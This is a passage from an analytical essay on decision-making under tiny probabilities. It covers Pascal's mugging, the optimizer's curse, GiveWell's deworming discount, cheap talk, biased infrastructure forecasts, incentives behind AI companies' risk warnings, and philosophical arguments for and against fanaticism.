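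Kaas also asks how much doubt it would take to favour international aid, which he puts at $1,000 per life saved. A search for large asteroids cost about $100 million, and he estimates that preventing all such impacts for a century would save 10,000 present lives in expectation, or one per $10,000. On those figures, asteroid work beats aid only if future people count for a good deal. For research on risks from AI, he cites an estimate from a talk by Anna Salamon that it saves eight present lives per dollar. Aid would save more present lives per dollar only if the chance that her estimate was right were below about one in 8,000, or one in 44,000 at GiveWell's newer figure of $5,500 per life.

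He regards such doubt as extreme, and treats the estimate as either right or worthless. But an estimate of eight lives per dollar is the kind that selection tends to bring to a donor's attention. Given the deworming case, an error by a factor of several thousand would not be astonishing, though a donor would need a reason to expect one that large.

An estimate can also be overcorrected. If an analyst has already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, a funder who then applies the formula counts the same prior twice. With a prior mean of 1 and an error with the same standard deviation as the prior, an estimate of 10 should become 5.5. A second correction would reduce it to 3.25.

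### Where would the prior come from?

Chris Smith, who was mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there, doubts that funders can make these adjustments in many of the cases where they need them. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that the Bayesian method may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records of its estimates and their results. But for most philanthropy those records don't exist, and for a new cause nobody has had a chance to collect them.

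Smith borrows the phrase "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman for a solution that depends on something harder to get than an answer to the original problem. He gives the example of an atheist who puts the probability of an all-powerful god at 2% but couldn't clearly explain why he didn't say 4% or 0.5%. Smith has the same trouble estimating the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He thinks of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settles on one in 1,000 as a compromise. A prior made from such guesses is mathematically precise only because the person writing it down chose exact numbers.

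Karnofsky had already admitted that he couldn't usefully state his own prior for charities, and that he trusted his intuition more than any formula he could write. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the calculation. If Karnofsky can't describe his, Smith suggests, then he is recommending careful critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

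The choice of prior can change the results a great deal. According to Karnofsky, when BeerAdvocate reduced its number of imaginary reviews, little-known beers overtook the popular ones that had led its rankings. David Barry, another commenter on the first post, tried several priors for the cost of saving a life by treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. He took a published figure of $100 per life and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by four orders of magnitude, but for $260 if they differed by only one.

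One reply to Smith is that funders who don't write down a prior still have one. A funder who takes an estimate at face value in effect assumes that all values were equally plausible beforehand, and one who ignores it in effect assumes that no estimate could be informative. Another reply is that selection also affects less mathematical methods. A funder who chooses the projects that the most experts or models favor will still tend to choose ones that were lucky in which experts or models were used. Both replies are correct, but they show only that some adjustment is needed, and Smith's complaint is that nobody knows how large it should be.

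It is more useful to try a range of priors and see whether the decision changes. In the original example, the choice is between bednets, which save 1,000 lives, and extinction research, which is estimated to save 8,000. Suppose that estimates for the research tend to be wrong by two orders of magnitude, and that a typical speculative grant of this size saves ten lives. If the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the research is worth about 320 lives, and the funder should choose the bednets. At 1.5 orders, it is worth about 5,000 lives, and the funder should choose the research. The funder at least learns that the decision depends on the width of the prior, but Smith could reasonably ask what evidence would show whether 1 or 1.5 is right.

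### The deworming discount

GiveWell has corrected a real estimate in this way. Much of the case for deworming rests on one randomised trial in Kenya, whose researchers followed the children into adulthood. An early follow-up found that men who had received two extra years of deworming as schoolchildren earned 25% more. GiveWell (2012) called this result counterintuitive because it had thought such a strong effect unlikely. It also noted that worm infections in the area were abnormally heavy during the trial, partly because of El Niño weather.

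Later surveys brought the estimate down to an income gain of about 10%. According to *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell's prior for the effect in that trial was about 1%, and its best guess after considering the results was about 1.4%. It therefore applied a "replicability adjustment", multiplying the trial's finding by 13%. It adjusted separately for places with fewer worms than the Kenyan schools had.

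GiveWell based the prior on evidence about deworming, not just a general suspicion of charities. *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, a working document on the calculation, considers the direct evidence on earnings alongside three ways deworming might raise them: nutrition, cognition and years of schooling. For nutrition and cognition, it combines results from several studies and converts them into an effect on income. If deworming improves weight or test scores only slightly, a 10% rise in income is hard to believe unless deworming works in some other way. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) warns that the mechanism is unclear and that every method GiveWell has used to calculate the adjustment has significant limitations.

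Raising the best guess from 1% to only 1.4% after a trial finds 10% means giving the trial about 4% of the weight, so the prior is firm. If the prior and the trial's errors both follow bell curves, the errors' curve must be a little under five times as wide as the prior's. A second trial of the same size that also found 10% would raise the best guess only to about 1.8%, and it would take more than 20 such trials to bring it halfway from 1% to 10%.

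Few people would be so stubborn. *The case for funding new long term randomized controlled trials* argues that a successful replication should move GiveWell strongly away from its 13%, and might show that deworming works through a mechanism GiveWell hadn't considered. That reaction is sensible, but it fits a prior with a heavier tail than a bell curve, in which a 10% effect is unlikely but not nearly impossible. Shulman's objection applies here too, on a smaller scale.

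The 13% is also correct only for the result the trial actually produced. With the same prior and the same error, a finding of 20% would lead to a best guess of about 1.8%, or 9% of the finding. Multiplying by 13% would instead give 2.6%. A fixed percentage is convenient in a spreadsheet, but it would discount larger results too little.

Despite these weaknesses, critics can challenge the adjustment by disputing how much a gain in weight is worth in earnings, or by paying for another trial. A funder comparing ways to prevent extinction has few intermediate results of this kind to measure.

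### Planning for one's own mistakes

The error can also come from the person making the decision. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal may still meet members of the gang of muggers, and he intends to judge each one's honesty when they meet. His friend Arnauld suggests that he should expect to misjudge it, decide now how he will respond to each estimate he might later make, and bind himself to that plan.

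They start with a simple case in which half of the muggers have a $10^{-16}$ probability of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a $10^{-20}$ probability. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so whatever he estimates, the true average is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a reward that would bring him an apparent 50% profit. If Pascal says $10^{-16}$, the mugger promises $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ happy days. The true expected value of that offer is about 0.75 of a day, and Pascal would give up the equivalent of one day, so he should refuse. If he says $10^{-20}$, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 days.

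The best plan is therefore to turn away muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. This follows from the same logic as the adjustment for charities, though Pascal finds it bizarre. Surprisingly low estimates are probably too low and surprisingly high ones too high, so both should move towards the average. Pascal objects that if he knew his estimates were worthless, he would ignore them. Arnauld replies that Pascal's judgement is somewhere between useless and perfect, and that Pascal might also misjudge how much to trust it.

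Russell then supposes that Pascal has some skill at estimating probabilities. Measured in orders of magnitude, the true probabilities follow a bell curve centred on $10^{-16}$ with a standard deviation of two, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld tells him to divide an estimate of $10^{-12}$ by 225. This correction would protect Pascal from a mugger whose offer has an apparent expected utility of 100 times the wallet's value, but not from one whose offer has 1,000 times.

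These figures don't follow from the model. For an estimate of $10^{-12}$, the standard formula gives a posterior centred on $10^{-14.8}$ with a variance of 2.77. Adding 1.15 times the variance, or 3.19, to the exponent gives an average probability of about $10^{-11.6}$, slightly *higher* than Pascal's estimate. One gets the numbers in Russell's August 2022 text only by using the posterior's precision, 0.36, in place of its variance.

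| Pascal's estimate | Russell's correction | Recalculated correction |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | divide by about 5,000 | divide by about 9 |
| $10^{-12}$ | divide by 225 | multiply by about 2.6 |
| $10^{-20}$ | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by about 900,000 |

Pascal should therefore accept the 100-fold offer at $10^{-12}$ and expect it to be worth about 260 times his wallet. He would have reason to refuse it only if his estimate were above about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, which in this model happens about once in 50 encounters. This is because the prior is centred on $10^{-16}$, but its few high values raise its average to about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, and the correction increases any estimate below that average.

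Correcting the mistake strengthens Russell's main conclusion. Arnauld concedes that planning for errors changes how large a promise has to be to persuade Pascal, but doesn't make him immune. With the recalculated figures, the plan usually makes him easier to mug.

Arnauld also hopes to help future donors choose between nets that ward off fevers and "magical machines" that would benefit far more people if they worked. He argues that if errors are symmetric in orders of magnitude, estimates of small probabilities will be too high on average, so these donors should scale down their estimates for long shots. He is right about the average, but the correction for a particular estimate depends on the prior, and small changes to the prior can reverse the advice. If the true probabilities in Pascal's case had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead of two, Pascal should divide an estimate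 of $10^{-12}$ by about 370, and he could refuse the 100-fold offer after all.

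## What happens when money and influence follow the estimates?

A funder that corrects its estimates for error assumes that the correction won't change the errors. That is reasonable for errors caused by bad luck or careless spreadsheets. But applicants can study the funder's formula and adjust their figures to suit it, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

Imagine that the funder publishes the formula it uses to rank proposals:

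$$\text{score} = \frac{p \times S}{C}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the project works, $S$ is the number of lives at stake and $C$ is the cost. One applicant wants $5.5 million for research with a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing human extinction. If $S$ is the eight billion people now alive, the research would save 800 lives in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save 1,000, so the funder buys bednets.

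The applicant could improve the score by lowering $C$, but would have to do the work for less money. A higher $p$ would invite questions about how the research is supposed to succeed. Raising $S$ is easiest, because the applicant only has to add a sentence about future generations, and that sentence may well be true. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, another 72 billion people will be born over the next 550 years if humanity survives. Including them multiplies the stakes by ten and raises the estimate for the research to 8,000 lives.

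A health charity can't do this with a measured effect. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 children in a district die before age five, and a vitamin programme would save one of the 20. To claim that the programme saves ten, the charity would need a trial to support the claim. By the usual statistical standards, a trial designed to detect an effect that large needs about 2,300 children in each of two groups, and at $100 a child it would cost about $460,000. Because the programme saves only one child in 1,000, the trial has about one chance in 75 of showing ten or more saved per 1,000. A charity that repeated the trial until it got such a result would spend about $34 million on average.

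The exaggeration is therefore mostly in the stakes, which nobody can check. In the first year, a few applicants count future generations and win grants. The losers see why they lost and do the same the next year. If the funder responds by raising its bar to 10,000 lives, it excludes the nets, because their estimate can't be raised to match. The extinction researchers can clear the new bar by counting 800 billion people instead of 80 billion. After a few rounds, the scores mostly measure how many future people each applicant was willing to count.

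None of this requires dishonesty. Applicants who sincerely expect a vast future will win the grants, hire staff and train the next group of applicants. Applicants can also exploit the formula by choosing what to submit. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who select first, knowing how the regulator will select afterwards. Suppose 20 research groups each have ten equally good ideas, estimate them honestly and submit only the one with the highest estimate. The funder picks the highest of the 20 estimates it sees and corrects for that by subtracting about 1.9 standard deviations. But that estimate is the highest of 200, so on average it is about 2.75 standard deviations too high.

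A reward can create more of the problem it was meant to reduce. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a funder paid researchers for each new threat to humanity they identified, the researchers would probably report many.

### When a claim carries no information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender tells a receiver about something only the sender knows, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message can convey more when their interests match more closely.

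An applicant who wants the largest possible grant, whatever the project is worth, conveys nothing. If the funder gave more money for "huge stakes" than for "modest stakes", every applicant would write "huge stakes", including those with modest projects. In terms of Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{claims huge stakes} \mid \text{stakes are huge})}{P(\text{claims huge stakes} \mid \text{stakes are modest})} = 1$$

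so a funder who understands the applicants' motives should have the same odds after reading the claim as before. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a course at MIT, gives the sender who always wants the same decision as a standard case in which messages are uninformative.

Applicants' messages can carry some information if each applicant wants only a little more than the project deserves. Suppose the right grant is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $10 million. Each applicant wants $1 million more than the right amount, and dislikes getting more than that as well as less. Applicants can't credibly report exact figures, because they would all add $1 million, but they can credibly say whether the right grant is below or above $3 million. The funder then pays the average for that range, $1.5 million or $6.5 million.

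An applicant who deserves $2 million wants $3 million, which is closer to $1.5 million than to $6.5 million, so the applicant tells the truth. One who deserves $3 million wants $4 million, which is equally far from both amounts. If applicants wanted an extra $2.5 million or more, the funder could not rely on even this rough message and would do best to give everyone $5 million.

Someone who only wants money can still give useful information by comparing two of their own projects. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from a half to two-thirds, and the seller has no reason to lie because they gain equally from selling either. A research group could likewise credibly rank two of its projects, though it couldn't credibly claim that both were excellent. Wolitzky is unsure how robust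 this is, since a group that even slightly preferred one project might rank it first even if it were worse.

Applicants can exploit funders who take inflated claims at face value, and a funder can maximise expected value without believing every claim. A funder who knows why applicants write "huge stakes" uses the same probabilities as it would have without the claim. But an applicant who has found a real emergency can only write the same words as everyone else, so the funder will ignore that claim too.

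Some real applicants are honest and others exaggerate. Suppose that one project in 100 has huge stakes, that half the applicants tell the truth and that the other half always claim huge stakes. A claim of huge stakes then raises the probability that a project has them from 1% to about 2%. If nine applicants in ten tell the truth, a claim raises it to about 9%. Liars therefore benefit most from false claims in a field with a reputation for honesty.

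The cheap-talk result doesn't fully protect Pascal either. If he learns nothing from what the mugger says, he keeps the credence he had before. If value has no upper limit, that credence may already be enough to make him pay.

### Forecasts that somebody could check

Nobody can check a claim about extinction against the outcome and use the result to adjust the next claim. The effects of incentives are easier to study in transport planning, where forecasts influence funding and researchers can later compare them with actual costs and passenger numbers.

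*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual construction costs of 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build. The projects were in 20 countries and worth $90 billion in all. Actual costs exceeded the estimates in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average across all projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

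"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (2002) argues that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improved. Yet the underestimates were as large as they had been 70 years earlier. Optimism could explain why the errors ran in one direction, but it is unlikely, the paper argues, that a whole profession would stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from experience. It concludes that lying is the best explanation, because a low estimate helps get a project approved and planners rarely suffer for it afterwards.

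Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data don't show what anyone intended. For evidence of intent, they rely on Martin Wachs's earlier interviews about American transit planning, in which planners, engineers and economists told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't claim to have final proof.

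Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) also compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* The rail forecasts were 106% too high on average, or 65% if two unusual German lines are included. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they missed in both directions, and actual traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average. Forecasting is hard for both, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why only the rail forecasts were skewed so heavily towards overestimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail promoters compete harder for funds. Deliberate slanting was the second most common reason that managers and researchers gave for inaccurate rail forecasts.

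Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) object in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that the optimizer's curse can produce the same pattern from honest estimates, because governments tend to build the projects that look cheapest. Better forecasting may not remove the effect as long as some error remains.

Researchers used a simulation to test how far selecting projects by their estimated returns could lead to cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, even if the errors in the estimates were random. They took 461 investments that had competed for a place in a Swedish transport plan, treated the official costs and benefits as true, and added random errors. They then selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both were around 30%.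 Studies of real projects have found average cost overruns of between zero and 50%, so selection could account for much of those overruns.

The objection also weakens the contrast between rail and road. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that the bias grows as competition gets tougher, because a smaller share of the candidates is chosen. If rail projects face more competition, lying and selection would each make rail forecasts worse. But the 106% error in passenger forecasts is more than three times the 30% or so in their simulation. For selection alone to explain it, selection would have to be much tighter or the underlying errors much larger. They accept that the evidence of deception is substantial and say they can't refute the conclusion that forecasters lie, but they reject inferring it from overruns.

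Flyvbjerg and Bester enlarged the sample to 2,062 projects in 104 countries in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), and found that forecasts typically overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50% and 200%, depending on the type of project. On their averages for rail, a line forecast to return two dollars of benefit for every dollar of cost would return about 94 cents. They acknowledge that selection may have affected the sample. They also name optimism as a root cause alongside deliberate misrepresentation, whereas the 2002 paper rejected optimism as a primary cause.

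In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed 292 Swedish projects through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases caused most of the rise. Governments rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, so a project could get in on a low early estimate and stay in when a more accurate one came out higher. Eliasson thinks this creates an incentive to understate costs at the beginning, when they are hardest to check.

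Some exaggeration in transport forecasting is therefore deliberate, but nobody knows what share. On average, promoters overstated the benefit-cost ratio by a factor of between 1.5 and 3, even though the actual costs and passenger numbers would eventually be known. Some forecasters have been taken to court, including over a Sydney road tunnel that went bankrupt after fewer than half the predicted cars used it. Someone who overstates the number of lives at stake in an extinction by a factor of 1,000 does not risk being proved wrong by later figures or taken to court.

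### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney responded that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

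Expected-value reasoning would give a 1% chance one-hundredth of the weight of a certainty, but Cheney's rule gives it the full weight. Suppose that a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and that a military operation to prevent it would kill 5,000. If the attack has a 1% probability, its expected death toll is 1,000, so the operation would kill more people than it could be expected to save. Someone following Cheney's rule would count all 100,000 deaths and go ahead. The rule is also easier to exploit than expected-value reasoning, because an informant who can raise the estimated probability of a threat from 0.5% to 1% can trigger the full response.

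Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the administration's wider response to terrorism, including the decision to invade Iraq. His account of what officials thought in private relies largely on interviews with former officials. In public, the administration claimed to be far more than 1% sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had them, and that October the intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. The government also didn't apply the doctrine consistently. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, the United States entered talks with it. The doctrine may have made officials more willing to act on weak evidence about Iraq, but it can't by itself explain the invasion.

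One part of the evidence did come from a source with a motive, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. The defector told the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam. Because Powell presented the claim as fact, the failure came from believing a source with a motive and had little to do with tiny probabilities.

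### Do AI companies gain from dramatic claims?

Critics make a similar charge against companies that warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford to follow expensive rules more easily than a small rival can. The next month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that governments would regulate openly released models out of existence.

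Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to such criticism the week after Sacks's post. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's main customers, so harming them would hurt its own business. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it is less relevant to openly released models from large competitors, or to the advantage of seeming to be the responsible company in a dangerous industry.

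Companies can also gain by exaggerating the benefits. Investors will pay more for a share in a technology that might transform the economy, and governments may hesitate to restrict it. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI presented AI as a source of prosperity and asked for protection from state AI laws. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of abundance have the same commercial effect, since both make the product seem more powerful than it is.

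These motives are real, but they don't always lead a speaker to want a higher number. A company that calls its product dangerous may attract investors who take that to mean it is powerful, but it may also attract lawsuits, stricter rules and nervous customers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists AI companies themselves among the risks. This is some evidence that he isn't seeking lighter treatment, but it is only a statement, and a company might hope to gain trust by making it. The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Meta was releasing open models when LeCun complained about attempts to restrict them.

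Claims deserve more weight when making them requires a sacrifice that a liar would be unwilling to make. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to statements that speakers can withhold but cannot falsify. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* discusses economists' work on speakers who "burn money" to support their words. The sacrifice has to be harder for someone who doesn't believe the claim, or liars would make it too.

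Giving up a product launch could be a cost of this kind. For example, an AI company might cancel a planned release and explain that the model did not reliably follow its instructions in internal tests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that shelving a model costs a company $500 million in sales, and that releasing an unreliable model would lead to $2 billion in lawsuits and repairs. A company that believes its model is unreliable would expect to save $1.5 billion by shelving it, while one that believes its model is fine would expect to lose $500 million, unless it values a reputation for caution at more than that. The decision to shelve the model would therefore be better evidence of what the company believes than a press release, though the company could also have commercial reasons that it doesn't mention. It would also be evidence about the reliability of only one model, and would add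 little to claims about human extinction.

Some people have given similar warnings after giving up jobs in the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. He may be wrong, but a wish to raise Google's share price doesn't explain his warnings.

A motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false. Lock manufacturers profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. If an AI company would warn of disaster whether or not disaster was likely, its warning is not evidence either way, and someone who thought the probability was 5% before hearing it should still think so. They should lower that figure because of the warning only if they have reason to think that companies warn more when the danger is small.

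## Is it irrational to be exploitable in this way?

When philosophers argue that someone is irrational because others can exploit them, they usually have a money pump in mind. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for any swap that gives him something he prefers. If he starts with tea, a trader can swap it for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, charging a penny each time. He ends up with the same drink and three pennies less, and nothing he might learn about the world could make that a good result for him.

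Paying Pascal's mugger once differs from being money-pumped, because Pascal is almost certain to lose but not guaranteed to. Sensible people also accept likely losses. A household that insures for 20 years against a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of fire has a 98% chance of never making a claim. Pascal's odds are far worse, which may be a reason to think him foolish. But a money-pump argument requires that he lose whatever happens, and a single payment doesn't meet that condition.

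A policy can also be exploitable because it attracts claims. Suppose the news that Pascal pays brings out 999 frauds for every mugger he would otherwise have met. If he can't tell them apart, his credence in each should fall from $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-19}$. A promise of $10^{18}$ days then has an expected value of a tenth of a day, which is worth less to him than his wallet, so he maximizes expected value by refusing unless the muggers promise more days. A funder that rewards large stakes and never revises its trust in applicants makes the same mistake Pascal would make by keeping his old credence.

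That leaves the question of whether it is irrational to accept an almost certain loss for a vast prize when the probabilities are correct.

### Fifty thousand trades

One argument for accepting such losses starts from trades that seem hard to refuse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%.

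| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 99% |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | 50% |
| 4,603 | $10^{4,603}$ | 1% |
| 50,000 | $10^{50,000}$ | less than one in $10^{21}$ |

After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die the same night. They could have stopped after ten trades with a 99% chance of ten billion years. But every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises that number never has a reason to stop.

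Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. It may be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight". Or it may be non-transitive, meaning it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

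If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a payoff large enough to make the next small cut in probability worth accepting. A finite number of these cuts can take the probability from 1 down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge the impression that timidity is the mildest of the three. It may seem mild because a person who stops trading already has an enormous payoff to protect. In the raffle, a ticket has a one in ten chance of winning, and a win triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks like an excellent change, since saving ten times as many lives is 99 times as likely as saving one fewer.

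Suppose we make this change 1,000 times, each time multiplying the number of lives saved if the mechanism works by ten and saving one fewer life if it fails. The final version has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1,003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A transitive theory that prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number must reject at least one of those changes. The same reasoning applies to harms, such as years of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is if anything less plausible there, because additional years of misery don't seem to matter less as they add up.

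The remaining option is to accept every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. If the dying person prefers the first ticket to the last, their preferences are circular, and the devil can use them as a money pump. He can lead them through the 50,000 trades and then sell them their original ticket back for one day of the year it promises. By repeating this, he can make them certain to lose most of the year, whereas keeping the last ticket would have made a loss only almost certain.

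### From bednets to ancient Egypt

Wilkinson accepts recklessness. In his main example, Dyson's Wager, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly save one life or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that computers made from positronium might run forever. If they did, they could support infinitely many blissful artificial lives. The universe probably doesn't have the right structure for this, and the donation would probably make no difference even if it did. Wilkinson argues that the donor should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in $10^{100}$.

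Most people's first reaction is to find this absurd. Wilkinson distrusts that reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a good reason not to rely on intuition about one-in-a-million odds, but it is weaker support for the claim that odds of one in $10^{100}$ should decide anything.

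His positive arguments include a version of the devil's trades, but he concedes that a critic might not mind saying that some cuts in probability are never worth making. He gives more weight to what happens when a choice is scaled up.

Suppose someone treats no outcome as worth more than saving ten billion lives. They prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving five billion lives to saving 1,000 for certain, because the gamble saves 5,000 in expectation. If both options save 100 times as many lives, their preference reverses. The gamble's 500 billion lives count as only ten billion, so its expected value is 10,000 lives, less than the 100,000 they could save for certain. Wilkinson thinks this reversal is unjustified if each life matters as much as the last.

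A critic can avoid such reversals by saying that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a certain good, however trivial. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no prize at the lower one is better than the most trivial good at the higher one. Few people could say whether a real project's chance of success is above or below that point.

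Wilkinson's strongest arguments build on an old objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects the average. This seems wrong, since the couple can't change anything that happened in ancient Egypt.

He argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem even if they value total happiness rather than the average. On some of their theories, adding the same amount of past happiness to every outcome can change which option is better, so the facts about Egypt matter directly. A theory can rule this out, but then *uncertainty* about Egypt can matter instead.

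A simplified version in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, which uses a distant planet in place of Egypt, shows how. Suppose the safe option creates one happy life for certain, and the risky option has a 1% chance of creating 101. Nobody knows how many happy lives the planet holds. There is a 1% chance that it holds none, and a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. The risky option happens to succeed exactly when the planet is empty. Adding the planet's lives to those the choice creates gives these totals:

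| Total happy lives | Probability with the safe option | Probability with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The risky option differs only in moving a probability of 0.01% from a total of 1 to a total of 101. It is therefore better by stochastic dominance, a principle hardly anyone rejects. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. If the distant planet is irrelevant to the choice, the risky option must also be better without it.

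The same construction works for any probability $p$, as long as the prize is larger than $1/p$ lives. For a one-in-a-trillion chance, slightly more than a trillion lives is enough. An expected-value maximiser would set the same threshold, although the argument does not depend on the premise that anyone should maximise expected value.

In Wilkinson's own version, the risky option's success has nothing to do with the remote events, but the uncertainty about those events has to be heavy-tailed. For a sure gain of one life against a one-in-a-billion gamble, the curve he uses has a width of at least a billion lives. Wilkinson admits that a historian may know enough about Egypt to rule out such wide uncertainty, but the uncertainty could equally concern distant galaxies.

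Wilkinson also considers the Indus Valley civilisation, a contemporary of ancient Egypt about which archaeologists know less. Suppose that uncertainty about the Indus Valley makes the risky option better. A donor who rejects fanaticism must then say that this option is better. But they also know that years of research could remove the uncertainty and that, whatever the research found, they would conclude that the option is not better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

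He also answers the complaint that fanatics almost always lose. One person may not live long enough for their gambles to succeed, but how well the world goes depends on a great many people's choices, and across enough choices, even very unlikely gambles sometimes succeed. With Pascal's odds of one in $10^{16}$, if a mugger approached each of the world's eight billion people every day, they could expect one success in about 3,400 years. The reply also works only if the gambles are independent, as lottery draws are. If there is no Seventh Dimension, every promise that depends on its magic fails, however many people pay.

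### A gamble better than any of its results

The principles behind these arguments also cause problems for fanatics. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell begins with the idea that events nobody can affect should make no difference to a choice. He tests it with a version of the St Petersburg game that creates $2^n$ happy lives if the coin first lands heads on toss $n$. The expected value is again infinite.

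Suppose the same series of tosses decides how many lives begin on Earth and on a distant planet. Each gets $2^n$ lives, so together they get $2 \times 2^n$. A different arrangement adds one toss of a second coin. If that coin lands heads, Earth gets one life and the planet gets $2 \times 2^n - 1$. If it lands tails, the planet gets one life and Earth gets the rest.

Each place, taken by itself, now has one chance in two of getting 1 life, one in four of getting 3, one in eight of getting 7, and so on. That is the original game with one life fewer at every step, so the new arrangement is worse for each place. Yet the lives in the two places always add up to $2 \times 2^n$, the same total as before. The first arrangement is therefore better if Earth and the planet can be judged separately, but the two arrangements are equally good if only the total number of lives matters.

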